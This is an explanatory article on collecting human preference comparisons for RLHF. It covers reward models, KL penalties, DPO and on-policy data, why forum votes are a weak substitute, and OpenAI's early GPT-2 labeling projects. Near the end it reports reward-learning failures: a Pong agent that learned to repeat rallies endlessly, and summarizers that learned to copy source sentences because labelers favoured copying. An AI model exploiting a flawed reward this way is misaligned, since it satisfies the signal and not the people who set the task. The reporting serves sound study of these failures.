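# Collecting Human Preference Data on a Language Model's Own Outputs

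## What is a comparison between a model's own outputs, and how is it used in training?

Human preference data records people's judgments about which of two or more texts is better. In language model training, a model usually writes the texts, and the judges, known as labelers, are usually paid. Developers use the judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one part of post-training, which turns a model that merely continues internet text into a useful assistant. Other parts are imitating example answers and reinforcement learning on problems, such as mathematics, whose answers a program can check. Developers use preferences when a program can't check the answer. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, based on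 the book, gives the examples of which poem is better and which tone is kinder.

### One prompt, many completions

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The starting text is called the prompt, and the text generated from it is called the completion. If the model gives "blue" a 60% probability and "clear" 20% after "the sky is", both words will appear in repeated runs. A hundred-word answer involves many of these random picks, so two runs rarely produce the same text.

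The probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used this to treat the model as a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the completion. Training changes the probabilities, so a retrained model is a new policy that is likely to produce different completions.

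A comparison records one human choice between completions of the same prompt:

(prompt, completion A, completion B, choice)

In one example from OpenAI's summarization project, a 20-year-old had asked Reddit for tips before a first date at the beach. One version of the model wrote summary A, which described a date with a girl the poster had met a few days before and asked what to bring and do. Another version wrote summary B, which mentioned that this was the poster's first date ever, that they would cycle there, and that the poster was nervous. A labeler who reads the post and picks B produces the record (post, summary A, summary B, B). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons with their 2020 paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

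The choice is relative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that the record still gives information about which completion is better even when both are wrong or both are right.

The format varies a little between projects. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four completions and asked for the best, because a labeler who has already read a long prompt can judge extra completions with little extra effort. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine completions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Pairs remain the basic unit, since a ranking of four breaks down into 6 pairs and a ranking of nine into 36.

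### Why people choose instead of writing or scoring

Labelers could write good answers for the model to copy, or they could score each completion, but developers found early on that both methods have drawbacks.

Some behavior is easy to recognize but hard to demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked with video games and simulated robots. They trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot to do backflips from about 900 human choices between clips one or two seconds long, which took less than an hour. It is hard to see how a person could have performed that backflip for the robot to imitate.

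The gap between judging and producing is smaller for text, since people can write summaries and answers themselves. Lambert still considers it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A model that learns only by imitation also tends toward the quality of its examples, including the weak ones. Stiennon and colleagues compared model summaries with ones written by Reddit users. Labelers preferred a small comparison-trained model's summaries to the users' 61% of the time, while they preferred those of an imitation-trained model ten times its size 43% of the time. Part of that margin came from length, because the comparison-trained models wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the rate for a larger comparison-trained model by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%.

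Labelers find it hard to score outputs consistently. One labeler's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5, or the same labeler's 5 a week later. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Ziegler and colleagues had the same trouble with fine numerical distinctions in early experiments, and tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful to the learning algorithm as scores.

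It is less clear whether comparisons also make learning easier. Christiano and colleagues ran a version of their system that learned from exact scores computed by a program instead of from comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, but neither approach was consistently better on the Atari games. The main reason to use comparisons is therefore that people can make them reliably. According to Lambert, teams now train on relative choices and often keep ratings as supplementary information.

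### From choices to scores

Developers fit a reward model to people's choices between completions so that they have a training signal for new completions that no one has judged. The reward model is a second model that takes a prompt and a completion and outputs one number, the reward, written r.

The link between numbers and choices comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p, and a judge picks A over B with probability p(A)/(p(A)+p(B)). Writing each strength as exp(r), so that r can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives the usual form:

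P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(−(r(A)−r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.5 and B a score of 1.5. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time, since 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73. Scores of 102.5 and 101.5 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the gap. The comparisons also don't determine how an answer to one prompt ranks against an answer to a different prompt, because no labeler compared the two.

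Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) equate one point of reward with about 174 Elo points in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes work at Anthropic that preceded its Claude models.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its predictions match the recorded choices. The measure of mismatch, or loss, for one comparison is

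loss = −log(1/(1+exp(−(r(chosen)−r(rejected)))))

or, in words, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeler actually made. Training lowers the average of this quantity over all comparisons.

| Score gap between A and B | Predicted share choosing A | Loss if the labeler chose A | Loss if the labeler chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
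| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A large gap in the wrong direction produces a large loss, so exaggerating the gap doesn't lower the average loss. If labelers chose A in 73 of 100 judgments of the same pair, the average loss is lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1. Disagreement among labelers makes the gap smaller, so the method can use noisy data without first resolving which labelers were right.

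The formula gives each completion a single score, so it can't represent circular preferences. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C even more often. Lambert notes that people's actual preferences shift with context and can be circular when the choices are complex. The formula also handles careless errors poorly, since a bored labeler can press the wrong button however large the gap in scores. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of responses were random. Still, the formula can fit well. Bai and colleagues tested its predicted percentages on choices held back from training and found them very accurate for a reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness. The predictions were slightly underconfident for a model also trained on judgments of harmfulness. Accuracy fell when both completions scored highly, as a policy's completions should if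 training succeeds.

### The three steps of training

The process normally starts from a model that has already learned to answer questions by imitating examples, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. (Many diagrams count that stage as the first of three and merge the first two steps below.)

Developers sample two or more completions from the model for each prompt in a set and send them to labelers, whose choices become the comparisons.

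To **fit the reward model**, developers copy a language model, often the fine-tuned one, and replace its last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on the comparisons with the loss above. They need a reward model because human judgment is scarce. Ziegler and colleagues used about 5,000 human comparisons for style tasks and 60,000 for summarization, but the reinforcement learning that followed used two million completions, which the reward model scored in place of the labelers.

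**Train the policy.** The policy writes a completion, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring completions more probable. The score has a deduction built in:

total reward = r(prompt, completion) − β·log(π(completion)/π₀(completion))

Here π is the probability that the policy in training gives the completion for that prompt, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the size of the deduction. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own completions, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, so the deduction is called a KL penalty. If training has made a completion 20 times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the deduction is 0.3. That deduction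 outweighs a reward gain of 0.1 but not a gain of 1.

The penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score, and it discourages the policy from settling on a single high-scoring answer. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, labelers judged only style, and the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic. How large the penalty needs to be is an open question. Bai and colleagues set their equivalent of β to 0.001, which reduced the reward by less than 0.1 at the divergences they typically saw, and they suspected they could have left the penalty out.

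*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss with β·log(π/π₀), so training raises the probability of the chosen completion relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model.

### Fresh completions and older labels

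In reinforcement learning, data is called on-policy if it comes from the current policy. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) apply the term strictly in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. They count data as on-policy only if the model produced it at the present training step, so samples from the starting model become off-policy as soon as training changes the model. Almost no human comparisons meet that standard, because labeling takes days or weeks and a model update can take seconds.

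People who work with preference data use the word more loosely. Lambert uses it for completions from the current family of models, such as the version that has just finished supervised fine-tuning. Datasets can include an even wider range of sources. Stiennon and colleagues took their summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, various baselines and Reddit users.

In the statement "RLHF uses on-policy data", "data" refers to the completions in the third step, which the policy generates throughout training and the reward model scores with no person involved. Even these can be slightly off-policy. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch before drawing the next, so the later passes used text from a slightly older policy. The completions that people judged may be much older. In the InstructGPT project, the 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning carried no human labels,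 and most of the comparisons came from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning. The reward model was then scoring output from a policy that had changed through further training, and its scores may be less reliable on that output.

Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of labeled pairs, with no new completions generated during training. In the original recipe, these pairs come from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues expected many users to take a public dataset instead. When the model that produced the dataset was unavailable, they first trained their own starting model to imitate the preferred completions, which narrowed the mismatch between that model and the data. Gao and colleagues point out that the limit comes from the data supply, not the algorithm, since DPO can also use new completions if something is available to judge them during training.

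### Written examples have no such tie to the model

Supervised fine-tuning uses a different kind of data. Each example is a prompt with one good answer, and training makes that answer more probable, token by token. There is no rejected completion to contrast it with, so it does not matter whether the model would ever have written the answer itself. OpenAI's labelers wrote such demonstrations for InstructGPT, and the training set covered about 13,000 prompts. Other models now write many of the examples, and Lambert reports that large synthetic sets work best on most tasks. These synthetic examples do not have to come from the model being trained either.

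People can also write demonstrations before the model exists. For supervised fine-tuning, Stiennon and colleagues used a filtered set of 123,169 Reddit posts with summaries by the posters. The posters had written these summaries for other readers, before OpenAI's model had produced any to compare.

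## Why could these comparisons not be taken from the internet?

People often judge texts online. Readers vote on answers to programming questions, and editors undo bad changes to encyclopedia articles. Some of these records contain millions of judgments, far more than any labeling project has paid for, so a developer might reasonably look there first.

A comparison must meet four conditions to be usable for training a model on its own outputs. Both texts must reply to the same prompt, and both must come from the model in training or a model close to it. One person must have read both before choosing. That person also needs to know what "better" means, because otherwise some people would choose the more accurate answer and others the more entertaining one.

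| Source | Same prompt? | Both texts from this model? | One judge read both? | Stated criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange votes | Yes, a question | No, people wrote them | Unknown | Loosely, usefulness |
| Reddit scores | Yes, a post | No, people wrote them | Unknown | Rarely |
| Wikipedia reverts | No, only the same passage | No, people wrote them | Usually, the editor | Often, vandalism |
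| Search clicks | Yes, a query | No | No | No |
| Rankings of machine translations | Yes, a sentence to translate | No, but machines wrote them | Yes | Yes, best to worst |

Search clicks are the weakest source. Users pick a link from its title and a few lines of text, before they read the page. Links near the top also get more clicks because of their position.

Wikipedia reverts are better in one respect, because an editor who undoes a change has normally looked at both versions and often notes the reason. But the text being edited isn't an answer to anyone's question. The rejected version is also often vandalism, whereas a model's weaker answer is usually a flawed attempt to answer the question.

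### What a vote measures

Forum votes are the most promising of these sources because several people often answer the same question, but many posts are unusable. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in data collected from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, most posts had a single reply and many replies had no upvotes, which left nothing to compare. The remaining posts still yielded about 15 million pairs, so finding enough pairs is less of a problem than working out what the votes mean.

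Time of posting affects a comment's score because early comments are visible for longer. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums, uses timestamps to deal with this. It includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score, since that comment did better despite less exposure. When the earlier comment has the higher score, either quality or exposure could explain the lead. This rule discards a lot of data, including every pair in which the earlier comment scored higher because it was better.

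Reddit shows a comment's current score, and a high score makes further upvotes more likely. A comment that gets a few lucky votes early on can therefore finish well ahead of an equally good one, and timestamps can't correct for that. The total may differ from what the same readers would have chosen with the scores hidden. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) also warn, in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, that an answer's position and presentation influence votes.

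Votes on a forum come from whoever happens to visit. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. Tastes also differ between forums, and the Stanford team warns that a model trained on votes from the cooking forum will poorly predict votes on the car-repair forum.

Voters also don't give their reasons, and may upvote a comment because it is correct, kind or funny. The Stanford team tried to limit this by choosing forums where users value helpful answers. Even there, one pair of comments in the dataset replies to a cook who wanted to break about ten pounds of raspberries down to the seeds. One comment suggested an enzyme and the other discussed how raspberry stains fade from a dress, and both had received at least one upvote.

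*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence about what votes reward. It draws on 317 million naturally occurring judgments of 2.8 million texts, including upvotes, paper acceptances and literary prizes. On Reddit's joke forum, the written criteria that best predicted upvotes were whether a joke was easy to share and whether it misdirected the reader. Those are good qualities in a joke, but they would be poor criteria for judging medical advice.

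Correctness counted for surprisingly little on a mathematics forum. Programs that checked formulas and proofs ranked an accepted answer above an unaccepted one at most 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Written criteria such as clarity and brevity reached about 65%. (The programs may have missed errors, or most answers may have been correct to begin with.)

Spangher and colleagues also estimated how much factors unrelated to quality help predict votes. A model trained on upvotes for short stories ranked a successful story above an unsuccessful one 79% of the time. Correcting for about 70 such factors lowered this by 5 percentage points, about a sixth of the model's advantage over guessing. So these factors distort votes, but the votes are still of some use.

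### The precedent in machine translation

Human rankings of machine translations come much closer to what developers needed. In an annual competition, the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), people compared the outputs of competing systems years before anyone trained a chatbot from preferences. In the procedure described in *Meta-Evaluation of Translation Evaluation Methods* (2016), a judge saw a sentence, a reference translation and the outputs of five randomly chosen systems, and ranked the five from best to worst. Ties were allowed, and a ranking without ties gave ten pairwise comparisons.

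Anyone can download every system's translations, along with the human judgments, from the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation's *Results and Collected Judgments* (2013) page. These records meet three of the four conditions, and they also contain human comparisons of machine-written text.

The judgments of machine translations were on the internet only because someone had organized their collection. In 2013, the judges were paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and researchers, who contributed judgments in proportion to the number of tasks they had entered. Translation researchers had already found that they needed to recruit people to read their systems' outputs.

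The workshop's judgments also had a different purpose. *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme, 2014) explains that a main product of the workshop was a ranking of the participating systems, which the organizers calculated from the pairwise judgments. The systems could stay fixed while people judged them. If a team later retrained its system, the old judgments still described the old translations. A developer training a model from preferences needs new judgments as the model changes.

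Researchers have used this kind of data to build automatic judges. Ye, Zhou and Lin (2007), in *Sentence Level Machine Translation Evaluation as a Ranking Problem*, proposed evaluating translations by ranking them, and their method agreed better with human assessments of individual sentences. *Remedy* (2025) applies reward modeling to the same task. These tools are closely related to the reward models in RLHF, but they learn what makes a good translation, which is little help in judging a poem or a refusal.

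The later translation data also shows how deriving pairs from scores can go wrong. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) notes that the organizers had moved from comparing systems to rating one translation at a time. To get pairs, they matched translations whose ratings differed by at least 25 points out of 100 and discarded the rest as ambiguous. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes COMET-RANK, a model trained on such pairs. It did well on individual segments but less well at ranking whole systems. Its developers suspected that it had learned to separate the clear cases and struggled with the others. Pairs built from forum votes carry a similar risk, since nobody compared those answers directly either.

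### The text does not exist yet

A better-designed forum could fix most of these problems by hiding the scores, showing answers in random order and asking voters to read two answers before choosing the more helpful one. But the votes would still compare answers written by people rather than the model's own outputs.

Suppose a model writes a 100-token answer and gives each token it picks a fairly high probability of 50%. The probability of that exact answer is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰, so a long answer is almost certain to be new. Memorized passages and short answers such as "Paris" are exceptions, but comparing two identical short answers provides little information.

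A comparison needs two of the model's completions and a person's choice between them, so finding one completion online wouldn't be enough. Even a complete record would go out of date the next time the model was retrained. A crawl of any size can only collect what someone has already published, so the developer has to sample the model first and then find someone to read the results.

A reward model trained on other people's texts can seriously misjudge a language model's answers. Rosset and colleagues trained a small reward model, with about 220 million parameters, on Stack Exchange votes. It gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly, and the researchers pointed to differences in style between human and machine writing.

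They also tested the vote-trained model on human choices between answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI model that used a search engine to answer questions. It agreed with the human choice 51.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Always choosing the longer answer would have scored 56.7%. A much larger model trained on Stack Exchange, with 7 billion parameters, reached only 56.1%. An open reward model that had trained on WebGPT comparisons reached 76.5%. It had the advantage of training on the same kind of comparisons used in the test, which is what developers pay labelers to provide.

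### Forum votes as preparation

Forum votes can still reduce the number of paid comparisons a developer needs. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested this at Anthropic. They started with an ordinary language model, trained it to predict preferences on millions of pairs from the web, and then fine-tuned it on a much smaller dataset. They called the middle stage preference model pre-training. ("Preference model" is another name for a reward model.)

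The web data came from three places:

- Stack Exchange supplied 5.8 million pairs of answers. Each answer's score was the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounded to a whole number, with an extra point if the person who asked had accepted it. Seven upvotes and eight upvotes both give a score of 3, so small differences often produced no pair.
- Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs of comment threads that were identical except for the last comment. The thread whose last comment had more upvotes counted as better. The researchers used only forums that they believed had good data.
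- Wikipedia supplied 1.4 million pairs of passages from before and after an editor had reverted suspected vandalism.

The final stage used seven datasets. One was Stiennon and colleagues' collection of summary comparisons, which includes many model-written summaries. Another was HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a described event. The other five covered ethical judgments.

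Pre-training helped most when fine-tuning data was scarce. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, it clearly improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters, but didn't appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still benefited, but less. Large models seem to learn something general about quality from web votes, and this helps less as more relevant comparisons become available.

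#### Good and bad worked better than better and worse

The researchers got a further improvement by discarding some of the information in the votes. Instead of training the model to prefer answer A to answer B, they attached labels to the texts and turned each pair into two new ones:

GOOD: A is preferred to BAD: A

BAD: B is preferred to GOOD: B

The model now had to recognize A as good and B as bad without placing them on a common scale. Compared with pre-training on the original rankings, this version raised accuracy by an average of 5 percentage points after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and 2 points after fine-tuning on 5,000.

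Askell and colleagues suggest that a model trained on rankings has to "unscramble" them later. For example, Reddit voters might rank a witty answer above a plain one, while people judging summaries prefer the plain one. A model that has learned Reddit's ranking in detail must first unlearn it, while one that has learned only a rough sense of good and bad can adapt more easily.

The researchers tested this idea with a toy experiment. They put a list of symbols in an arbitrary order, trained models on increasingly scrambled versions of it, and then fine-tuned them on the original. The more scrambled the first order was, the more slowly the models learned the second. With enough scrambling, pre-training was worse than no pre-training. Labeling the top half of the list good and the bottom half bad worked about as well as pre-training on a moderately scrambled order. These results fit the explanation,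 although symbols are much simpler than answers.

Pre-training on web pairs could also hurt performance on real text. Models trained only to pick the better text gained a little when fine-tuning data was very scarce, but eventually did worse than models with no such training. The benefit became consistent when the researchers also trained the models to imitate the better text. They suspected that models trained only to choose had relied on shortcuts such as length.

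#### Adding text from a model

People wrote both texts in all of these pairs. Askell and colleagues also made a version of the Reddit data that kept the better text from each pair and replaced the worse one with a sample from a language model. Pre-training on this version transferred much better to HellaSwag and somewhat better to the summary comparisons. The results on the ethics datasets, which contain no model-written text, were mixed.

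The pattern suggests that a reward model learns more from the kind of text it will score. HellaSwag is weak evidence for this, because all its wrong answers were model-written, as were all the losing texts in the new pre-training data. A reward model could have improved on HellaSwag by learning to give lower scores to anything that looked machine-written, which would not help it choose between two outputs of the same model. The summary comparisons are a better test, and the gain there was smaller.

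Askell and colleagues saw this pre-training as a way to get more out of human feedback, which they were also collecting. They asked users of their chat interface to pick the more helpful and honest of two responses from a model.

### How far votes can go

The best case for found data comes from Wang and colleagues at Alibaba and Fudan University. They asked whether preference models keep improving as they train on more votes, as language models do with more text. They first compared forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The model trained on Stack Exchange did clearly better than those trained on Reddit and Quora. They then trained models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs.

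More data helped on some tests and not on others:

| Kind of test | Example | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spot a polished answer that is off topic or contains a planted error | Steady improvement at all three sizes |
| Objective | Pick the correct answer to a mathematics or coding problem | None for the smallest model, some for the middle one, improvement throughout for the largest |
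| Subjective | Predict which of two answers a person or an AI judge prefers | Early leveling off, and sometimes a decline |

The first two rows challenge this section's argument. Many of the tests use answers that language models wrote, yet the reward model learned to find errors in them from votes on a forum. Forum data also did respectably on subjective tests. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs agreed with 62.8% of a set of votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. ArmoRM, an open reward model of similar size, agreed with 60.2%.

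Votes worked much better here than Rosset and colleagues found. A stronger starting model and a different test probably explain part of the gap, but no experiment has separated their effects.

Wang and colleagues also found less noise in the votes than the confounds would suggest. Pairs separated by one or two votes worked about as well for training as pairs separated by eleven or more. If luck had decided many of the close votes, the first group should have worked worse. The Stanford team, however, got higher accuracy on most of its test data by training only on pairs in which one comment scored at least twice as high as the other. Both results may be right, because the Stanford team was predicting Reddit votes, while Wang and colleagues were testing how well what a model learned carried over to other data.

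Pre-training on votes still helped after fine-tuning on conventional preference datasets, and the gain was again larger when data was scarce. With about 7,000 comparisons, pre-training raised the largest model's agreement with the Arena votes from 64.8% to 66.7%. With about 800,000, agreement rose only from 68.1% to 68.9%. When the researchers used the resulting reward model in their own RLHF process, scores on five in-house tests rose by 1 to 8 points, with the largest gain in coding.

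The third row of the table matters most for RLHF, because developers turn to human preferences mainly when no program can check the answer. Wang and colleagues think style explains part of the failure. Voters on Stack Exchange tend to favor longer answers. Early in training, the model was right 82% of the time when the longer answer had won, but only 57% of the time when the shorter one had. With more data, it relied less on length. Some of the test judges still liked long answers, so a less biased model could score worse. When the researchers corrected for length and formatting, the largest model did beat the middle one on most subjective tests. Adding more votes still didn't help, and the researchers don't settle why.

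They conclude that progress on subjective questions depends more on better ways of collecting and modeling people's judgments than on additional pre-training data. They also point out that programs and searches can now check many objective answers. Votes therefore help most on the questions where developers least need a reward model.

Spangher and colleagues give a different reason to use existing judgments, such as upvotes. They argue that asking someone to compare two texts is artificial, and that people being observed tend to fall back on preferences they can put into words. Votes may also capture taste that people can't explain. In the study's data, written criteria accounted for only 57% of the predictable signal in upvotes for stories, but all of it in editors' best-of lists. Across all tasks, community votes were the hardest judgments to capture in written criteria.

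A stated criterion makes labelers more consistent, but if Spangher and colleagues are right, it may also leave out part of what readers like. The evidence so far concerns predicting preferences, since they left reinforcement learning to future work. Their results don't show whether a model trained on story votes would write better stories.

### More model text online, mostly from other models

Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people have posted large amounts of model-written text online, and researchers have published collections of comparisons between model outputs, including some Arena votes. The first Stanford dataset used only posts from before 2023, when people still wrote nearly everything on Reddit. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* has since added Stack Exchange and grown to millions of pairs.

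A developer can download judgments of machine-written answers on many subjects, and these are a better starting point than forum votes alone. But most of those answers come from other companies' models or from older versions of the developer's own. People also tend to vote on a model's answers after its public release, when much of its training is over.

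## How were the first comparisons of language-model outputs collected?

Researchers at OpenAI worked out most of the process in two projects published in 2019 and 2020. In the 2019 project, labelers judged a language model's outputs while the model was still training. This caused so many problems that the researchers switched to collecting labels in large batches between rounds of training. The idea of asking people for judgments during training came from earlier work on games and simulated robots.

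### Judging an agent while it learned

Christiano and colleagues trained agents, programs that act in a game or simulation, by running three processes at once. The agent practiced to earn a high score from the current reward model. Software picked pairs of short clips from that practice and sent them to a person to compare. The reward model learned from the person's answers. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average, so a few hours of work could provide all the comparisons for a training run.

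The researchers asked for more labels early in training than later. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained agent, and the researchers requested labels less often as training continued. In the Atari games, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels so that the many old clips of an unskilled agent wouldn't outweigh the few new ones.

To test whether timing mattered, the researchers also tried asking every question before training began, and this version did poorly. In the tennis-like game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had learned only from clips of a beginner, so it captured only part of what makes good play. As the agent improved, it reached situations that no judged clip had shown. The researchers concluded that feedback generally has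 to continue during training.

A program that knew the true game score supplied the labels for this test, so labeler mistakes can't explain the result. But the test couldn't measure how well people cope with requests spread over a training run. In other runs, real contractors labeled at uneven rates, and the researchers suspected that this sometimes concentrated the labels in a narrow part of the agent's experience. Progress on the hopping robot was irregular because one contractor didn't follow the usual schedule.

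### Borrowing ratings of other systems

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained a text system on human judgments that someone else had already collected. They used ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had one human-written summary and four from different summarization systems. Five crowdworkers had rated each summary on a three-point scale.

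The five average ratings for each article yielded up to ten pairs, and a reward model trained on these pairs did slightly better than one trained to predict the ratings themselves. Böhm and colleagues then used the reward model to train two other summarization systems, neither of which had written any of the rated summaries. They also trained a version of one system on ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Three people rated both versions' summaries of 20 articles. The version trained on human ratings scored higher on 75% of the articles, and the ROUGE version scored higher on 15%.

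The result shows that the judged texts don't always have to come from the model in training. However, both systems used reinforcement learning only to select sentences from the article. Selecting sentences leaves much less room for surprising outputs than writing word by word, so using ratings of texts the model didn't produce was probably safer here than it would be for a chatbot.

### Labels on request for GPT-2

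Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which writes word by word. They gave it four tasks. Two were continuing a passage from a book, either in a positive and happy way or with vivid physical description. The other two were summarizing Reddit posts and summarizing news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

Scale AI, a data-labeling company, supplied the labelers. OpenAI's software sent Scale a prompt with four samples, and Scale returned the number of the sample a labeler had picked as best. The researchers explained each task with written instructions and example comparisons they had labeled themselves.

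In the live version of the system, labeling and training depended on each other:

1. Labelers judged samples from the original GPT-2, and the researchers trained a reward model on those choices.
2. The policy began training against that reward model. Software checked the number of labels against a schedule and paused training if the labelers had fallen behind.
3. The software sampled new completions from the current policy and sent them out for labeling, so that labelers always had at least 1,000 queries waiting.
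4. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 more times during the run. Each time they started again from the original GPT-2 and used every label they had so far.

The schedule for step 2 was a formula. Before the policy wrote its nth training completion, the number of labels had to reach

labels due = L₀ + (L − L₀)·(1 − (1 − n/N)²)

where L₀ is the number of labels at the start, L is the planned total, and N is the two million completions in the whole run. Suppose a project starts with 10,000 labels and plans for 60,000. A quarter of the way through training it needs 31,875, and halfway through it needs 47,500. As in the Atari and robot experiments, the labels came mostly in the early part of training. The retraining points were evenly spaced by number of labels, so the reward model also changed most often early on.

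Some queries contained two samples from the original GPT-2 and two from the current policy, to measure how often labelers preferred the policy's samples. The researchers then added these choices to the training data. They also sent 5% of all queries to five different labelers to measure agreement.

Labelers had to answer quickly, and labels typically came back about 30 minutes after the model wrote the samples, according to OpenAI's blog post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

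### Did live labeling produce better models?

The researchers also trained models with the same number of labels but collected all the labels before training, using only samples from the original GPT-2. They then compared the results on 1,024 prompts per task. Three labelers judged each prompt, and the majority decided.

| Task | Labels per model | Preferred the live version | Preferred the version with all labels collected first |
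|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Whether labels were collected in advance or during training made no real difference to the style tasks, which needed little data either way. With 5,000 labels collected in advance, labelers preferred the trained model to the original GPT-2 88% of the time for positive text and 86% for descriptive text. Models trained on 20,000 labels were hardly better. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models can learn to recognize positive text from very few examples. A reward model that can already mostly recognize the target style has less need for labels on the policy's latest outputs.

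The live version did win on summaries, though the researchers give its share for Reddit as 71% in their introduction and 64% in their results table, without explaining the difference. They also found that the other version often wrote inaccurate summaries. This fits the Pong result, but here real people supplied the labels.

The percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because training runs varied a lot. On Reddit summaries, the live model with 60,000 labels won 40% of comparisons against a live model with 30,000. The extra labels probably did no harm, so chance variation in training can apparently produce a gap nearly as large as the one between the live and advance versions. The researchers warned that a gap in ROUGE scores on the news task might be largely noise. Repeating the runs would have settled the matter, but each repeat needed more paid labels.

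Another difficulty is that labelers from the same company both trained the models and judged which model was better. A model could therefore win by matching the labelers' habits, and one of those habits turned out to be a serious problem.

### Labelers who rewarded copying

The summarization models trained with 60,000 live labels learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred their summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But they slightly preferred a simpler method, copying the first three sentences, which beat the trained model 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

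Copying did make the summaries more truthful. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found the trained model accurate in 26 cases on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model that had only imitated human-written summaries. The imitating model paraphrased more but often mixed up names or combined sentences wrongly. The instructions had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and hadn't mentioned copying, so to some extent the labelers were doing what OpenAI had asked.

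The researchers still thought the labelers were wrong about the human-written summaries, which the researchers found accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's explanation was that labelers wanted to work quickly and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." GPT-2 copied occasionally from the start, and training on the labelers' choices made it copy more and more.

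Agreement rates also showed that labelers and researchers were judging differently. The researchers took 100 of the queries that five labelers had answered, and two researchers labeled each one. The table gives the chance that two people picked the same sample out of four:

| Who judged | Positive continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
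| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

(These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, apparently by mistake.)

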